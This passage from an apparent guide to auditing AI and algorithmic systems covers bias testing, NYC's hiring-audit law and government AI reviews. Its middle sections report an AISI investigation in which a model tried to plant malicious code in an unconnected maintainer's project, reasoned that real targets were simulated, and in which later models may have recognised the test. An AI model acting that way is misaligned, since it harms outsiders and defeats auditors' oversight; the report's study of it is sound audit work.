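In the rest of the 8.0% (7.1% of all cases), a person who had passed would have failed after the reset. This is odd, because giving everyone the favoured group's features would have failed more than half of the 12.8% who passed. Age is a likely reason. Barach treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged because US law protects them, but older people tend to earn more, so resetting their age would lower their scores. An auditor using this method should check that the "favoured" values raise scores in the system under audit.

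When Barach changed every flagged decision to its result after the reset, the women's impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449. The overall pass rate would have fallen to about 6.6%, so part of that improvement came from failing people who had passed. The ratio stayed far below 0.80 because education and working hours, which Barach did not change, also differ between the groups. Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a person rather than correcting them automatically.

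### Subgroups and deliberate attacks

Subgroup tests are still worth running because they measure what happens to real applicants, who differ in many ways. They come closest to a controlled test when the auditor compares people who are alike in the way that matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients who had the same health score.

Pass rates are imprecise for small groups. About 80 of the 801 Texas applicants were Hispanic. If half of them passed, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and wider for Hispanic men alone. Missing records make the groups even smaller. Cen and Alur point out that the rules for New York City's hiring law do not let auditors use guesses about a candidate's race or sex, so anyone who did not report them is left out of the calculation. An employer that never asked could have thousands of candidates but no data on race or sex to analyse.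 In that case, the rules allow test data but give little guidance on how to create it.

In *adversarial probing*, also called red teaming, the auditor looks for inputs that make the system fail. The failure modes listed in the design analysis are a good place to start, and each answer can guide the choice of the next input. Cen and Alur note that choosing inputs this way makes an audit more likely to detect a violation than fixing them all in advance.

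One successful probe proves that a failure is possible but, as with SMACTR's tests, does not show how common the failure is in ordinary use. When probing finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, so the audit report should state who they were, how long they had and what they attempted.

### Replaying a case with one part replaced

Paired inputs can show that a system responds to a name, but not which part of the system causes the response. If the operator keeps detailed records, an auditor can look for that part by rerunning a recorded case with one component replaced.

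To explain the New York chatbot's false answer about refusing cash, an auditor with the recorded question, the passages the search retrieved and the instructions given to the model could run three replays:

| What the auditor replaces | What stays the same | Where the fault probably lies if the answer is now right |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved passages, with the text of the law | Question, instructions, model | The search |
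| The instructions | Question, passages, model | The instructions |
| The model | Question, passages, instructions | The model |

Before replacing any part of the system, the auditor should replay the case unchanged several times. Language models can answer the same question differently, so a wrong answer that appears only one time in five could disappear by chance when the auditor swaps a part. Even when a replacement corrects the answer, the replaced part may not have caused the error. A better model might answer correctly because it has the cash law in its training data, even though the search still fails. If no single replacement works, two parts may be at fault, and the auditor has to replace them together.

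Replay can test staff as well. An auditor who suspects that caseworkers simply follow a risk score could give the same old files to two similar groups of caseworkers, showing the score to only one group. If both groups reach the same decisions, the score probably has little influence.

### A replay that ruled out an explanation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replay to investigate an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise with access to the real internet, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

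The model's written reasoning had used the word "personas" for the people it was targeting, as if they were characters in the exercise. A natural explanation is that it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, clearer information should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it about the attack.

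After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions, so a lack of information does not explain its behavior. When the summary also included a section forbidding the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model's reasoning favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, its clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack details of the model's training. A stronger test would compare versions of the model trained with different rewards for finishing tasks, which would need the developer's cooperation.

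Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. An auditor of an AI agent should therefore watch what it does during a task and not rely on its answers about what it would do.

### How much a number of trials can show

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs. The observed rate is 20.9%, but another 43 runs would probably give a different figure. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If auditors repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

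For an observed rate p in n independent trials, the simplest 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 9 failures in 43 runs, it goes from about 9% to 33%. The formula works badly when there are few trials or failures, and with no failures at all it gives a range from zero to zero. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

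The estimated range is 11% to 35% for the 43 runs. After the direct order, there were 3 attacks in 25 runs, which gives a range of 4% to 30%. The order helped, but it could still fail almost a third of the time.

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate has a simpler formula, the *rule of three*. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n at 95% confidence.

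| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Possible failures in 100,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

So 300 clean trials may be reassuring for a film recommender but worrying for a tool that stops benefit payments. The auditor can also use the rule to decide how many trials to run. The auditor needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

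Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. Similarly, the eight versions of each teaching application describe one person's career, so Gaebler and colleagues grouped them by original applicant when they calculated their margins of error.

With paired pass-or-fail results, only the pairs with different outcomes show which group the system favours. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications, each with one man's name and one woman's name, and the outcome differs in 30 pairs. The man passes and the woman fails in 20 of these, and the reverse happens in 10. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the auditor should run more pairs before drawing a conclusion about bias.

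Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a fair system faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have the same problem, especially if auditors use earlier results to choose what to test next. One remedy is to confirm any surprising result on fresh data.

Auditors also have to decide what to presume when the evidence is thin. If they presume that a system complies until the data prove otherwise, a company benefits from handing over as little data as possible, whereas the opposite presumption gives it a reason to provide more. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. If auditors presume compliance, a fair system could never satisfy the requirement, because a significance test can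 reject the presumption of fairness but cannot confirm it.

### What each level of access permits

Which of these tests an auditor can run depends on what the company will show. The field usually divides access into four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Paired inputs, subgroup tests, probing | Causes inside the system, the builders' intentions |
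| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Detecting effects too small to change the answer | Most of the model's workings |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, checking whether more training removes safeguards | How staff use the system |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs and company documents | Checking what the model predicts, replaying recorded cases | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

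Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Developers can build many models from the same data and procedure, so an auditor who sees only the data and procedure cannot be sure how the finished model behaves. Black-box tests examine the finished model, reveal few trade secrets and still work when the developer changes the design.

Researchers disagree about how often black-box access is enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have blind spots but think full access is often unnecessary. The access needed depends largely on what the auditor wants to find out. Outputs and a realistic set of applicants may be enough to calculate selection rates under New York's law, but finding out why the rates differ usually takes more.

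Around 2017, for example, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Cen and Alur report that the company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. An outsider could have measured how much angry material people saw, but someone who read the ranking formula could also have seen a likely reason for it.

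Companies have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that even grey-box access can let someone work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An auditor who learns how a safety filter works could leak a way around it, and one who audits several companies could carry ideas between them. Logs and training data may also contain legally protected personal information.

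To reduce some of these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting auditors run deeper tests through a controlled interface without receiving the weights, giving them temporary accounts, and recording which files they open. These safeguards take staff time, which the companies may not have. Auditors are also short of time; Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

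In most deployed systems, auditors have more access to some parts than to others. A hospital may be able to show auditors its logs, staff rules and alert settings but have only black-box access to the model it bought. The audit report should therefore list what the auditors could see in each part, because a label such as "grey-box" covers only the model.

### Why a passed test may not carry over

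The test inputs may not resemble real cases. Auditors tend to write clear, complete questions, while real users may type in a hurry and leave words out. An auditor can instead test the system on a random sample of recorded inputs, with personal details removed. If the system has not launched, the auditor has to guess what people will submit, and the confidence interval does not account for the error in that guess.

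The system may also change after the test, which is why Gaebler and colleagues list the exact version of each model they used. Charnock and colleagues want companies to keep old versions available so that other evaluators can repeat a test. If an operator retests with the same test cases after each change, it can compare the results, but the cases gradually lose value if developers start adjusting the system to pass them.

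The most capable models are also difficult to test because they may recognise a test. Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, though they list manipulation of audits as an open problem. AISI's investigation, in which Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, gives more reason for doubt. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

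This fall may reflect a large improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from better behaviour and how much from models recognising the test. The possibility that the model's conduct was being tested appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but far more often in the reasoning of more recent Anthropic models.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had treated the targets as real.

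A simple model that scores CVs cannot recognise a test, but its supplier might recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. Auditors should therefore send test cases through the same channel as real ones, in the same format and at a similar pace. They should also arrange for the operator to cancel any resulting decisions. If the system does worse on real cases than on test cases of similar difficulty, auditors have reason to distrust the test.

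## Operating records, documents and interviews

Records of a system in use show what it did in real cases, whereas auditors writing tests have to guess at real conditions. But staff keep these records for their own purposes, and the people an auditor most needs to know about are often missing from them. Documents and interviews can fill some of the gaps.

The most useful record is a decision log. For each case, it should include the input, the model version, the model's output, the final decision, who made it, and when. Auditors also use four other kinds of record, each of which leaves out different information.

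| Record | What an auditor can learn | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | What the system recommended and what staff decided | Whether the decision was right |
| Later outcomes | Whether predictions came true | What would have happened after a different decision |
| Complaints | Kinds of failure that nobody had thought of | How common a failure is, or failures that people cannot notice |
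| Incident reports | How staff explain the failures they noticed | Failures that staff missed or kept quiet about |
| Staff overrides | Where staff and the system disagree | Which of them was right |

Records can also be wrong. In 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US tax agency, the IRS, reviewed the agency's chatbots and live chat. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell) reports that the agency's data on chatbot performance were unreliable, which limited its ability to tell whether the service was working. An auditor can find some false entries in a decision log by checking a few entries against the case files, and some missing entries by checking a few case files against the log.

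### What a safety total can hide

An auditor who calculates a failure rate has to choose which occasions to count, and that choice can determine whether a problem is visible.

Imagine a driverless taxi company whose cars have covered 100 million miles with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Several of the cars then drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody gets hurt, but the regulator bars the cars from freeways.

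The safety record and the ban are compatible. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no injury crashes. Closures also account for a tiny share of the miles. If one mile in 100,000 passes a freeway closure, the cars could handle all 1,000 such miles in the 100 million badly without much effect on the overall injury crash rate.

To measure this failure, an auditor would count the closures the cars encountered and calculate the share they handled properly. Miles are still a sensible denominator for judging whether an average ride is safer than an average human-driven one, though the result depends on which human drivers the company treats as comparable.

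Keeping the cars on city streets would address this failure directly, but nobody would know to do it from the crash total.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so an auditor who looks only at repayments cannot tell how many of the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

Tax agencies have the same problem when they use a model to choose which returns to examine. In 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor its AI selection models. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports that TIGTA found a high percentage of examinations had ended with no change to the tax owed. Examination results show how often the models pick the wrong return, but not whether there are errors in the returns that nobody examined.

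Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 100,000 returns, and examiners find errors in 600 of them, or 60%. The agency then examines a random sample of 500 from the other 99,000 and finds errors in 25, or 5%. If that rate holds across all 99,000, about 4,950 unflagged returns contain errors, and the model flagged only about one in nine of the returns with errors.

Random checks burden the taxpayers in that sample, most of whom did nothing wrong but still have to find their receipts. In some services, random checks would be indefensible. A child protection agency could not take children from randomly chosen families to test whether its model's recommendation to leave them at home was correct. An auditor there might look at cases where caseworkers did not follow the model's recommendation. This evidence is weaker because the caseworkers presumably had a reason, so those families may differ from the others.

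Hospitals are better placed to find missed cases, because staff can see whether a patient develops sepsis even if the alarm never sounded. But when an alarm leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the record will show a false alarm.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 shows that the choice of records matters a great deal even when the arithmetic is easy. The law covers software that substantially helps employers or employment agencies decide whom to hire or promote in the city. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

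An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The requirement has applied since 5 July 2023, but that does not show whether employers comply with it.

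The main measure is the impact ratio:

selection rate = candidates selected ÷ candidates considered

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 women and 60 of 300 men. The women's selection rate is 30/200 = 15% and the men's is 60/300 = 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 15%/20% = 0.75.

The law sets no minimum ratio and, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Law 144*, only requires auditors to calculate it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the law relies on the 0.80 rule but that there are no consequences for a tool that falls short of it. A ratio of 0.75 is therefore a warning sign under the federal employment guidelines but does not breach Local Law 144. If the tool had selected two more women,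 the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which is a good reason to report the counts too.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a candidate. Suppose 50 of the 200 women gave up halfway through the application form, so the tool never scored them, while all the men finished. Dividing by the remaining 150 women raises their selection rate to 20% and the ratio to 1.00. This calculation is right for an auditor who wants to know how the tool treats the people it scores. But an auditor of the whole hiring process should divide by 200, because dividing by 150 would miss that the form puts women off.

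### Candidates who do not give their sex or race

The city's calculation excludes candidates who did not state their race or sex, but an auditor can still work out how much they might affect the result.

Suppose that, besides the 200 women and 300 men, another 100 candidates did not state their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. In the worst case for women, all 20 were men and the 80 rejected candidates were women. The women's rate would then be 30/280 = 10.7%, the men's 80/320 = 25%, and the women's ratio 0.43. If instead the 20 were women and the 80 were men, the women's rate would be 50/220 = 22.7%, the men's 60/380 = 15.8%, and the men would have a low ratio, 0.69.

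Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation shows that the reported 0.75 relies on the assumption that candidates who left the question blank resemble those who answered. That may be false if candidates who expect discrimination are more likely to leave it blank. If the ratio stayed above 0.80 even in the worst case, the auditor could disregard the blanks.

### Why the measure for scores can miss bias

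Many hiring tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. The city's first draft rules required auditors to compare the groups' average scores. A revised version replaced the average with the median, the score that separates the higher half of all candidates from the lower half. The auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest one.

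Using the median score as the cutoff works if the employer interviews half the candidates, but few employers do. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit company Holistic AI, show that both versions of the measure have this weakness. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median scores, but one group's scores are more spread out. Both versions equal 1 however large the difference in spread. A high pass mark would favour the group with the wider spread, and a low one would favour the other group.

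Filippi and colleagues also analysed data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. The company supplied the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. Since 50 is the middle of the scale, they did not expect the pass mark and the median to give very different results. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of these, at least one group's ratio was below 0.80 at the real pass mark while the median measure raised no warning. All the data came from one company, so three in 20 should not be treated as a general rate, but the result shows that the problem occurs in real data as well as in invented examples.

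Their remedy is for the auditor to calculate the impact ratio at every possible pass mark, then report either the average ratio or the share of pass marks at which the ratio is at least 0.80. Their examples weight every pass mark equally, although a ratio calculated at a pass mark that rejects 10% of candidates is irrelevant to an employer that rejects 95%. If the employer has a fixed pass mark, the auditor can calculate the ratio there. The full range is more useful when recruiters pick from a ranked list and stop at a different point each time.

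### Other gaps in the law's measures

Galdon Clavell also carried out the Barcelona audit. She and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these New York audits. Their complaints come from experience, but some of their proposals would also create demand for the company's more comprehensive product.

The law did not say where an audit's data must come from or how old they may be. The mix of groups in some published audits makes Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the candidates were not from New York. They want auditors to use only data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make audits easier to compare, but a small employer might have too few candidates for a meaningful ratio.

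Auditors may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino argue that this excludes some of the people the law is meant to protect. In their census table for the city, about 346,000 people belong to combinations of race and sex that each fall below 2%, including Native Americans and people of more than one race. The exclusion has a statistical basis, because one decision can greatly change a ratio based on nine people. The city's rules reduce the harm by requiring auditors to publish the number of candidates and the selection rate for any category they leave out.

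The ratio also leaves out hiring decisions made after the tool's selection. Suppose that managers interview the 30 women and 60 men whom the tool selected, and hire six of the women and 24 of the men. The employer has then hired 6/200 = 3% of the women who applied and 24/300 = 8% of the men. The ratio for the whole process is 0.375, half the figure for the tool. An employer could comply with the law by publishing 0.75 and never calculate the lower number.

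The auditor usually has to accept the employer's data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one with its developers and auditors present, to check that the data came from the real system. Employers would have a reason to be honest even if regulators examined only a few systems a year.

### When staff overrule the system

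A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that staff approve whatever it recommends. To tell which, an auditor needs cases in which the right answer later became clear.

Suppose a model made 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff overrode 50. If 40 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, staff caught 40% of the model's errors and overrode ten correct recommendations. If only five were wrong, staff did no better than if they had picked 50 cases at random. The override rate is 5% in both cases, so a target for the rate would be useless or harmful, since staff could meet it by changing decisions arbitrarily.

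Timestamps in the log can help when outcomes are missing. A reviewer who approves a 30-page file eight seconds after opening it has not read it. A longer interval does not prove that the reviewer read the file, because it may have been open while they were doing something else.

### Whether staff carry out a safeguard

Financial auditors ask separately whether a safeguard would work if people followed it and whether people do follow it. Suppose a benefits office requires a caseworker to review each case before the office stops a payment on a model's recommendation. The design is poor if caseworkers see only the model's score, because they have nothing to check it against. A better design gives them the claimant's file, time to read it and the authority to disagree. Even so, a caseworker with 80 cases to clear by Friday may approve every recommendation without reading the files.

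In a *walkthrough*, the auditor follows one real case from beginning to end with the people who handled it. Each person shows the auditor what they did, on the screen they used, and the auditor compares this with the written procedure. A walkthrough is a quick way to find poor design, such as a review screen with no link to the case file, and steps that nobody wrote down. But the staff know that the auditor is watching, and one careful review does not show how they handle cases when they are busy.

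The auditor therefore also takes a random sample of past cases from the list of stopped payments. Sampling from completed review forms would miss any case that nobody reviewed. For each case, the auditor checks that an authorised person completed the review before the payment stopped and gave a reason that fits the file. If all 60 cases in a sample pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

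A completed form does not prove that the review was good. The auditor can ask an experienced caseworker to repeat the 60 reviews without seeing the first results. If this caseworker finds 12 wrong recommendations and the original reviewers stopped only three of them, the office is carrying out its safeguard but getting little protection from it. More supervision might not help, and the auditor should re-examine the safeguard's design.

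### Asking people what they do

Interviews can uncover habits that leave no record, although people tend to describe the official procedure when asked what they normally do. A better question is "What did you do the last time you disagreed with an alert?", because the auditor can look up the case afterwards.

It also helps to interview managers and front-line staff separately, because a clerk is unlikely to admit in front of a supervisor that nobody reads the files. If several clerks independently describe the same shortcut, it probably exists, but the auditor still needs the log to find out how often they take it. People are poor at remembering how often they do something, and anyone who might be blamed has a reason to play a problem down.

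Documents have the opposite weakness. They record what an organisation meant to do, but often little about what happened next. Two government reviews from 2026 show what auditors can and cannot learn by combining documents and interviews.

### The review of AI at the IRS

TIGTA's *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026, judged the IRS against Memorandum M-25-21, which sets out the White House Office of Management and Budget's rules for how federal agencies use AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must take minimum precautions with these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

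The IRS's written safeguards are substantial. Its policy provides for independent reviews of every high-impact use of AI and allows officials to overrule a colleague who decides that a system presumed to be high-impact is not.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that programme managers and data scientists told TIGTA in interviews that they had been checking the quality of the data for their AI systems. However, when TIGTA reviewed the documents for five uses of AI, it found numerous testing procedures described for one and no testing documentation for the other four. The unit responsible admitted that better records would probably improve its decisions about risk, but it had not made them a priority.

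The staff may have done every check without writing anything down, done only some of the checks, or remembered them as more thorough than they were. An auditor could narrow this down by asking a data scientist to open the code for one check, show when it last ran and run it again. If nobody can, the IRS cannot know whether the check would still pass, even if staff did run it before.

TIGTA warned that without written procedures, AI outputs could be inaccurate or biased. The concern is reasonable, but missing procedures are not evidence that any taxpayer received a wrong decision. Five cases are also too few to describe the whole agency. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

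The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendation to standardise its data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use. This implies that some of these systems had been running without an assessment, and *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some uses. Both replies are management's own statements of what it has done or will do, so a later auditor would need to sample new projects and look for the data checks.

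### The review of AI in New York City's government

In a 2023 audit, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli described AI governance in New York City's agencies as "incomplete and ad hoc". The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. He recommended adopting a common framework for AI, finding the gaps in existing policies, and adding policies to close them.

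DiNapoli's follow-up, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only "partially implemented" all three. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for data quality, its monitoring of accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use. Some of this had already been expected in October 2025, when the office's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) said that new or updated policy documents would appear "imminently".

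City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that the city made some progress. It defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and began assessing the risks of AI tools. But these assessments were voluntary or advisory, so an agency with a risky tool and a tight deadline could skip one without breaking any rule. This is a weakness in design, which auditors could not find by sampling completed assessments.

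The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI, and until it has one, a small number of complaints is not evidence that its tools work well. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to create the process. The office was due by June 2026, and City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six posts for it.

DiNapoli's follow-up measures how far the city had carried out three policy recommendations as of April 2026, not how well any tool performs. A city could carry out all three and still run a chatbot that gives unlawful advice, and an agency with no policy might be using a tool that works.

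The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In response to the follow-up, its spokesperson said the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may have reported more fully or bought more tools, but the list's length doesn't show what is missing in either case. The IRS has had similar trouble. GAO found tools missing from the agency's inventory, and 65 of the 126 listed uses were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or still in research, so an outsider would have seen fewer than half.

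An auditor can look for unlisted tools in purchase records and network traffic. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recommended that the IRS search its traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI services and block further access. Such a search can identify use that staff might not admit to in an interview. It does not show whether an employee pasted in a taxpayer's file or asked a harmless question, and it misses use on employees' own phones.

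## Linking each failure mode to its evidence and rating the risk

By this stage an auditor may have a table of possible failures, several hundred test results, a year of logs and notes from a dozen interviews. The central step is to work out which part of a suspected mechanism each piece of evidence supports. The auditor can then see which parts have no evidence and investigate them before rating the risk.

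### Testing each link separately

Most mechanisms that end in harm have four links. A *triggering condition* brings out a *fault*, people or safeguards fail to catch it (*missed detection*), and someone suffers a *harm*. For each link, the auditor writes down what they would expect to observe if it holds and if it does not. An observation that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence about the link, even if the auditor makes it many times.

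The New York chatbot's false answer about refusing cash could cause harm like this:

| Link | What the auditor suspects | Expected if true | Expected if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Shop owners ask whether they may refuse cash | The question appears regularly in the logs | Almost nobody asks it |
| Fault | The chatbot answers that they may | The false answer recurs when the auditor repeats the question | The chatbot gives the correct rule |
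| Missed detection | Owners believe the answer despite the warning on the page | Owners who asked did not check the law | Owners looked up the law or phoned the city |
| Harm | Shops turn away customers who have only cash | Shops changed their policy after using the chatbot | Those shops still take cash |

Reporters established the fault by questioning the chatbot, but this could not show how many owners ask about cash or whether any customer left a shop without buying anything. The city should correct false legal advice regardless. However, an auditor who reports that the chatbot harmed cash customers also needs evidence for the other three links.

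Missed detection is the easiest link to forget. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, guidance for US government auditors, lists three ways a safeguard can fail: poor design, incorrect set-up of a good design, and poor practice. In the benefits office where a caseworker must review each case before a payment stops, one branch might never have installed the review screen, and training its caseworkers would not fix that.

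A chain is also less certain than any of its links. If an auditor is 80% sure of each of four links, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 41% sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴). Spending a day on the most doubtful link will therefore usually help more than running another hundred tests of a fault that nobody disputes.

### A scale of support

An auditor can grade the evidence for each link on a four-level scale. The scale is this report's synthesis of auditing and safety engineering practice, and no standard requires it.

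| Level of support | What the auditor has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the design | A diagram, document or FMEA shows that it could happen | It may never happen |
| Reproduced in a test | The auditor made it happen under controlled conditions | Real cases may differ from the test cases |
| Observed in operation | Records show it in real cases | The cause may be something else |
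| Confirmed by a fix | The failure stopped when someone removed the suspected cause | Another change at the same time may have stopped it |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give a simple example of confirming a suspected cause by fixing it. An AI risk-management system kept crashing after long use, and its engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted user data or overheating. They updated the code that manages memory, and the crashes stopped. The evidence would be stronger if they put the old code back on a spare machine and the crashes returned, because cooler weather could also have stopped the crashes if the cause was overheating.

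Few of the failures described earlier reach this level. The health score comes closest, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested their change to its prediction target only on past records.

A link can reach a higher level of evidence without reaching every level below it. For example, a log can show that a hiring tool rejects more women but not why, while a paired test can show that the tool marks down women's names even if there is no evidence that a real applicant lost an interview. The auditor should therefore record every level a link has reached, not just the highest.

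### When tests pass and complaints continue

Suppose the benefits office's model passes all 300 of an auditor's test cases, yet claimants keep complaining that it has wrongly stopped their payments. It would be a mistake to split the difference and report a moderate problem. Several explanations fit, and they call for different responses:

- The test cases leave out the people who complain, such as those whose income changes from week to week.
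- The office changed the model or its settings after the test.
- The model is right, but a later step goes wrong, for example when a clerk enters its recommendation in the wrong file.
- The failure is rare. Even 300 clean trials cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 200 errors in 20,000 cases.
- The decisions were correct, and the claimants object to the rules.

The quickest way to separate these failure modes is to rerun the disputed cases on the version of the model that passed the test. An experienced caseworker should first decide the right answer in each case, without seeing what the model or the office did. If the model gets the cases wrong in the rerun, the test cases were too narrow or too few. If it gets them right but the log shows a wrong recommendation, the office has probably changed something. If both the rerun and the logged recommendation are right but the payment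 still stopped, the fault came after the recommendation.

The auditor's 300 tests covered people with steady wages, so they reveal little about people without them. GAO requires evidence to be relevant, and warns that a large volume does not make up for a lack of relevance. Judged on reliability alone, the tests would outweigh the claimants' complaints. Under GAO's *Requirements* on evidence, what auditors observe or calculate themselves is generally more reliable than what they learn indirectly, and a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than someone with an interest in the result.

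Sometimes the auditor cannot settle the conflict, perhaps because the office kept no record of the disputed cases. GAO's guidance then allows several responses, including narrowing the audit's scope, describing the uncertainty in the report, and reporting the limitation as a finding. The last is often the most useful here, because an office that cannot reconstruct why it stopped someone's payment has a problem even if the decision was correct.

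### The four parts of a finding

The rules on evidence belong to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which US auditors use for government programmes. The current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. A finding in these standards has up to four parts. The gap between men and women in Barcelona would look like this:

| Part | What it records | Barcelona |
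|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What ought to be the case | An impact ratio of at least 0.80, a US guideline that a Spanish auditor would have to adopt by choice |
| Condition | What the auditor found | A ratio of 0.786 for vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000 |
| Cause | Why the two differ | Unknown. Registration, the platform's filters or the analysts' choices could explain it |
| Effect | What follows from the difference | For every 1,000 women considered, about 20 fewer shortlisted than at the men's rate |

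GAO does not require all four. If an audit set out only to measure the gap, the finding is complete without a cause. The agency still needs to know the cause to choose a repair, so an auditor who has not found it should write "unknown" rather than a plausible guess such as "insufficient training". GAO suggests checking whether the evidence makes a convincing case that the stated cause is the main one, and a guess would fail that check.

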